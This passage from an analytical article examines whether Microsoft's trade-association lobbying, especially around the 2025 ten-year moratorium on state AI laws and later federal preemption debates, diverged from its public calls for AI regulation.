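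ITI's requests on frontier models have centred on the government's ability to test them. Mike Flynn, testifying for ITI and its 80 member companies before the Senate Banking Committee in June, asked Congress to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and increase its funding (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). The center, formerly the AI Safety Institute, assesses what frontier models can do and develops security standards. Microsoft had dropped the institute from its own lobbying reports by then, but ITI, which it has paid, was still lobbying for the renamed center.

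Flynn also asked for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model to copy its abilities. ITI wants Congress to consult industry before it writes such a law, so that the law doesn't disrupt legitimate work. Flynn similarly argued that when lawmakers regulate AI models, they should consider the effects on cloud companies, data centers and chip makers. That is a reasonable point, but ITI could also use it to object to almost any strict rule.

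Much of the testimony was about exports. ITI supports H.R. 6996, a bill that would write into law a federal programme promoting American AI exports. It also backs a $215 million budget increase for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls. But it criticised the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track the location of exported AI chips. Flynn argued that mandatory tracking would add to foreign fears that Washington controls American technology.

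Flynn also said that Congress should leave the details of export controls to the agency rather than fix them in law for years. Microsoft, however, reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have written a rule on chip sales into law. ITI's members include both chip makers and the cloud companies that buy from them, so it can't represent all of them equally on chip sales.

On 7 December 2026, ITI (2026) announced a federal safety framework for frontier AI, aimed at the Congress that takes office in January. It described the plan as the technology industry's proposal for "a unified regulatory approach". ITI has moved from supporting government testing to proposing its own regulatory scheme. How close the scheme is to BSA's proposal depends on whether its duties are binding and which state laws it would displace.

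The Chamber went further than BSA on state laws by supporting the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025. Microsoft summarised the Chamber's general approach in 2024 as favouring limited government and preferring voluntary participation to regulatory requirements. Microsoft therefore belongs to at least one group that has asked for mandatory duties for frontier AI and another that tends to oppose mandates.

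### Microsoft's rules for memberships

Microsoft reviews its trade association memberships every year for their business value and their fit with its policy agenda. It says belonging to a group "does not and should not imply our endorsement" of all the group's positions. It also says it won't support groups that spend "an abundance of their resources" working against Microsoft's business interests and policy agenda. Microsoft doesn't define "an abundance", so a group could oppose it on one important AI bill and still pass the review.

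Since July 2010, Microsoft has told associations not to spend its money on independent expenditures or electioneering communications. Independent expenditures are payments for messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate and aren't coordinated with a campaign. Electioneering communications are broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election. The ban doesn't cover lobbying, so an association can use Microsoft's dues to argue for a moratorium.

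Microsoft sometimes leaves trade associations, as it did in 2021 when it quit the Internet Association, a lobbying group whose members included Google, Amazon and Meta. Carnevale's *Microsoft ditches Internet Association, a major lobbying trade group* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company reviews memberships "to ensure alignment with our policy agenda". The association had the largest non-deductible amount on Microsoft's 2021 list, $300,000. Microsoft did not say which policy, if any, had caused the split.

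On climate, Microsoft has gone beyond general rules and published a detailed comparison. *Sustainability Policy Alignment* (2024) compared the company's positions on eleven policies with those of eight organisations, including ITI, Business Roundtable and the Chamber, and marked each organisation as supporting, opposed, mixed or without a position on each policy. The report disclosed disagreements with Microsoft. The Chamber opposed proposed rules that would have made companies disclose their emissions, and both the Chamber and Business Roundtable opposed the Inflation Reduction Act as a whole while supporting its climate provisions. Where a group's position differed from its own, Microsoft promised to "redouble efforts" to bring the group closer to its view.

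InfluenceMap criticised the report for covering only American groups and for omitting Microsoft's seat on the Chamber's board. The omission matters because a board member has more chance to change a group's position, and more responsibility for it, than a company that only pays dues. The report also contained no deadline or threshold for leaving a group that didn't change its position.

Microsoft's public policy page has a heading for climate alignment but none for AI, and its downloads in June 2026 included no equivalent report on AI. The climate format could easily be adapted to show, for instance, where Microsoft, BSA, ITI and the Chamber each stand on preemption, mandatory duties for frontier developers and chip export controls.

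## When has this lobbying diverged from Microsoft's own calls for regulation?

The clearest divergence came in mid-2025, when trade associations that include Microsoft campaigned for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The bill proposing the moratorium contained no federal rules to replace those laws. Microsoft's stated position was narrower, and the evidence that its lobbyists pushed for the moratorium comes from unnamed sources.

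A company can call for AI regulation and also ask Congress to override state laws without contradicting itself, as long as federal rules replace them. Asking Congress to block state laws without replacing them contradicts a call for regulation, because it leaves less regulation than before. A company that stays silent while a group it pays campaigns for such a ban is harder to judge. It hasn't asked for the ban itself, but its dues help fund the campaign, and it could publicly disagree.

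### Microsoft's public position, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Microsoft published a blueprint, *Governing AI*. Its first recommendation was to build on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had finished four months earlier. Other recommendations went well beyond voluntary guidance. Microsoft wanted AI that controls power grids, water systems or traffic networks to run only in licensed data centers, according to *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (Kahn, 2023). These systems would also need "safety brakes" that quickly return control to people.

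Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted powerful AI models to be licensed. City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* quotes him comparing such models to aeroplanes, buses and cars. He said a model would probably have to pass a safety review before release, and "in our view it probably should get a licence". He added that licensing would require a licensor, so a government body could have blocked a model's release.

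In September 2023, Smith (2023) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put Congress on the path to proper safety standards. The framework included licensing of advanced models by an independent body. Smith also said Congress should replace Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what users post, with approaches better suited to AI.

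In *Winning the AI Race*, written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, Smith (2025) no longer proposed licensing AI models. He asked for faster permits for energy projects, more electricians, research funding, open government data and AI training. He also wanted the government to drop numerical caps on exports of AI chips. He did not propose rules for frontier models or request preemption.

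The hearing was about competing with China, which explains some of the change. But *Senate Hearing 119-143*, the official record, shows that senators also asked about regulation. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the country needs NIST to set standards. Smith said yes, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said it could be helpful but wasn't necessary. In written answers afterwards, Smith agreed that "thoughtful, risk-based guardrails are necessary" and supported the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But he described the standards he wanted as voluntary and led by industry, whereas in 2023 he had wanted developers of powerful models to get permission.

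Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, asked at the same hearing about a ten-year "learning period" on state AI regulation "or some form of federal preemption". *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes Smith's reply as measured support for "giving the country time", as limited regulation had done for early internet commerce. Smith said that many details remained to be settled but that federal leadership on product safety and "pre-release reviews" would help the industry grow.

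Cruz had asked about a moratorium and preemption in one question, so Smith's answer doesn't clearly endorse either. Giving the country time sounds like a moratorium, but pre-release reviews would require federal action. Brown and O'Brien also noticed a change in tone. Five years earlier, Smith had praised Washington state's new facial recognition law as a "significant breakthrough."

By July 2026, Smith complained that the federal government had too few rules. Citing a cybersecurity risk, the Commerce Department had used export-control law in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models. In an interview, Smith called this "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). He thought the government was right to act on the risk,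 but said export controls were the only tool it had.

Smith also said that frontier models need to be assessed before release. He had made a similar point in 2023 and again, more briefly, in May 2025, so Microsoft has kept this part of its position, but not its support for licensing. A June 2026 executive order had set up voluntary pre-release reviews and explicitly avoided licensing, and in his quoted remarks Smith did not call for licensing to return. He wanted the government to have more tools without being "heavy-handed", which could mean mandatory testing or something much weaker.

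### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its wording covered much more than frontier models, including software that helps decide who gets a job or housing.

The bill passed the House by one vote. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, partly to satisfy a rule that provisions in a budget bill must concern the budget. States that took the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. On 25 June he released a version that let states keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection laws, even where they affect AI.

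Supporters said a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. INCOMPAS made this argument the day before the Senate vote. In its *Cruz AI Framework* (2025), chief executive Chip Pickering called a temporary pause "essential" and "breathing room" for a comprehensive national framework. Supporting the pause would have been compatible with supporting regulation if Congress had used the time to write those rules.

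The moratorium did not oblige Congress to do so, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that without a clear plan for a federal response, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Microsoft's experience with privacy law supports that objection. Smith told the Senate in written answers that the company had advocated a comprehensive federal privacy law since 2005, and he was still asking for one twenty years later. A ten-year pause on state AI laws could easily have expired before Congress passed a federal one.

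Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic of the moratorium, briefly agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during voting on amendments, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Hawley, whose licensing framework Smith had praised in 2023, was among the Republicans who had vowed to remove it.

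The associations tied to Microsoft did not all take the same position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements, includes statements from the Chamber and ITI. BSA published its own statement.

| Organisation | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | "Strongly" supported the ten-year moratorium |
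| INCOMPAS | Called a temporary pause essential |
| ITI | Supported the AI provision but did not name the moratorium |
| BSA | Neither endorsed nor opposed the pause, and asked for national standards |
| Microsoft | Supported federal preemption for frontier models, with room for states |

In its statement, ITI praised the $500 million as money for AI infrastructure and asked for a "predictable national framework". This was less direct than the Chamber's endorsement, but the provision tied the money to the moratorium, so ITI was asking senators to keep both when it urged them to prioritise the provision.

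BSA, which appears to receive more of Microsoft's money than any other association, was the least enthusiastic of the four about the moratorium. Its lobbyist Craig Albright said the moratorium was meant to address a "worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws. He then said BSA supported clear national standards that would strengthen AI security and public trust (BSA, 2025).

### How much of the campaign was Microsoft's?

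On 18 June 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that lobbyists for large technology companies were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban on state AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Other accounts of the report list the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Pickering, a former congressman, defended the plan on the record as "the right policy at the right time for American leadership". PYMNTS says he had lobbied for it on behalf of INCOMPAS's members, which include all four companies.

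These two pieces of evidence may not be separate. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, describes the Financial Times as reporting that "a lobbyist" working on behalf of the four companies was pushing for the moratorium. Pickering fits that description. If the report was mainly about him, it shows that INCOMPAS lobbied for the moratorium, which INCOMPAS never hid, and reveals little about what Microsoft's own lobbyists did. If the unnamed sources meant lobbyists whom Microsoft employs or hires directly, the report is much stronger evidence against Microsoft.

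Microsoft was slow to explain its position. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*, published on 11 June 2025, reported that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple had "stayed largely quiet" and did not respond to requests for comment. Later that month Microsoft declined to comment to the Guardian, which amended its story on 24 June to add a statement from Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs.

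The Guardian's amended story, *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*, includes Humphries's full statement. He warned against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security" and said Microsoft therefore supported federal preemption on the security and safety of frontier models, "while still carving out space for states" where they have traditionally had authority. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) quoted only the warning in an article about the industry's drive for the moratorium, which made Humphries sound like he supported it.

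In his full statement, Humphries asked for much less than the House bill would have done. A state law on automated hiring decisions, for example, has little to do with the security of frontier models. But he didn't say whether Microsoft supported the moratorium then before the Senate, or whether preemption should wait until Congress had written federal rules. He also referred to traditional state authority, much as Cruz's committee did when it said its own text preserved states' traditional powers over consumer protection and the use of people's likenesses. Microsoft might therefore have wanted something narrower than Cruz's bill or been content with that bill.

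The Guardian's story is also poor evidence that Microsoft was divided. Its original headline said that Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, had warned that the ban on state regulation would "hold us back". The newspaper corrected this in the same amendment. Horvitz had said that regulation "done properly" can speed up progress in AI, and his quoted remarks don't criticise the moratorium.

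There is some evidence that Microsoft held back from asking for preemption. Earlier in 2025 the White House had invited comments on its AI Action Plan. Obsolete reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for preemption in their submissions, while Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention it. In written answers to the Senate, Smith described part of Microsoft's submission, which urged the government to use existing cybersecurity standards and to invest in NIST. His description is consistent with Obsolete's account, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the submission mentioned preemption.

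Obsolete also reports that Microsoft did not belong to TechNet, which had asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were members. Microsoft had not formally opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, although it said it would prefer a national law.

A political consultant advising opponents of the moratorium told Obsolete that Microsoft's lobbying was "pretty tame" compared with that of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. A technology lobbyist told the same publication that the big companies all wanted the moratorium but had avoided asking for it directly because that might look greedy. Both sources are anonymous, so the consultant's remark in Microsoft's favour deserves similar weight to the lobbyist's.

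The two remarks are consistent with Bloomberg Government's reporting that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations" such as the Chamber and INCOMPAS. A company could do so because it wanted the moratorium without the blame, or because it had no strong view. INCOMPAS also represents smaller data, energy and infrastructure companies, so Pickering's words can't be treated as instructions from any one member.

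The dues Microsoft has paid to INCOMPAS and the Chamber still matter, as does its seat on the Chamber's board. Microsoft's membership rules allow an association to disagree with it, but they don't prevent Microsoft from disagreeing in public. Amodei publicly criticized the moratorium in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". Humphries issued a statement on preemption a week before the Senate vote and could have added that Microsoft opposed blocking state laws without federal rules.

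Microsoft bears some responsibility for the campaign because it helped fund the groups behind it and didn't publicly object. It is plausible that Microsoft also lobbied for the moratorium directly, but the published evidence doesn't establish that. The company's silence on a bill without federal safety rules fits poorly with its calls for such rules.

### Does Microsoft want blanket preemption?

The push to override state laws continued after the Senate vote. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly backed the idea, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Microsoft regularly lists the defence bill in its lobbying reports, but those entries don't show whether it lobbied on preemption.

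The 2026 newsletter *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, from The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, lists Microsoft with Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI among companies "pushing for blanket AI preemption, which would ban state AI laws". It draws on a report by Public Citizen but cites no statement, filing or meeting that shows Microsoft asking for this.

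On the public evidence, the charge misstates what Microsoft has asked for in its own name. Humphries's 2025 statement is the most direct reply to it. Preemption limited to the safety and security of frontier models would leave states free to regulate most uses of AI, including in hiring and housing. BSA's issue-by-issue proposal of January 2026 is also much narrower than a blanket ban.

Tech Oversight's accusation is a fairer description of what the Chamber wanted in 2025, and Microsoft helps to fund the Chamber. Humphries's statement was about a year old when Tech Oversight made the accusation, and companies change their positions, as Microsoft did on licensing. A newer statement would be a better answer, particularly one specifying whether federal rules must come before states lose their powers.

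In a July 2026 interview, Smith complained that Washington lacked proper rules and tools, which is hard to reconcile with wanting no regulation at all. But Nolan doesn't report him endorsing a bill or discussing state laws.

Microsoft has a commercial reason to want clear federal rules. Smith told Nolan that customers abroad "will not buy what we have to sell" unless they are confident of a continuous supply, and the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models had damaged that confidence. This motive makes his call for clearer rules more believable, but it is much weaker evidence of how strict he wants them to be, since weak rules can be as predictable as strong ones.
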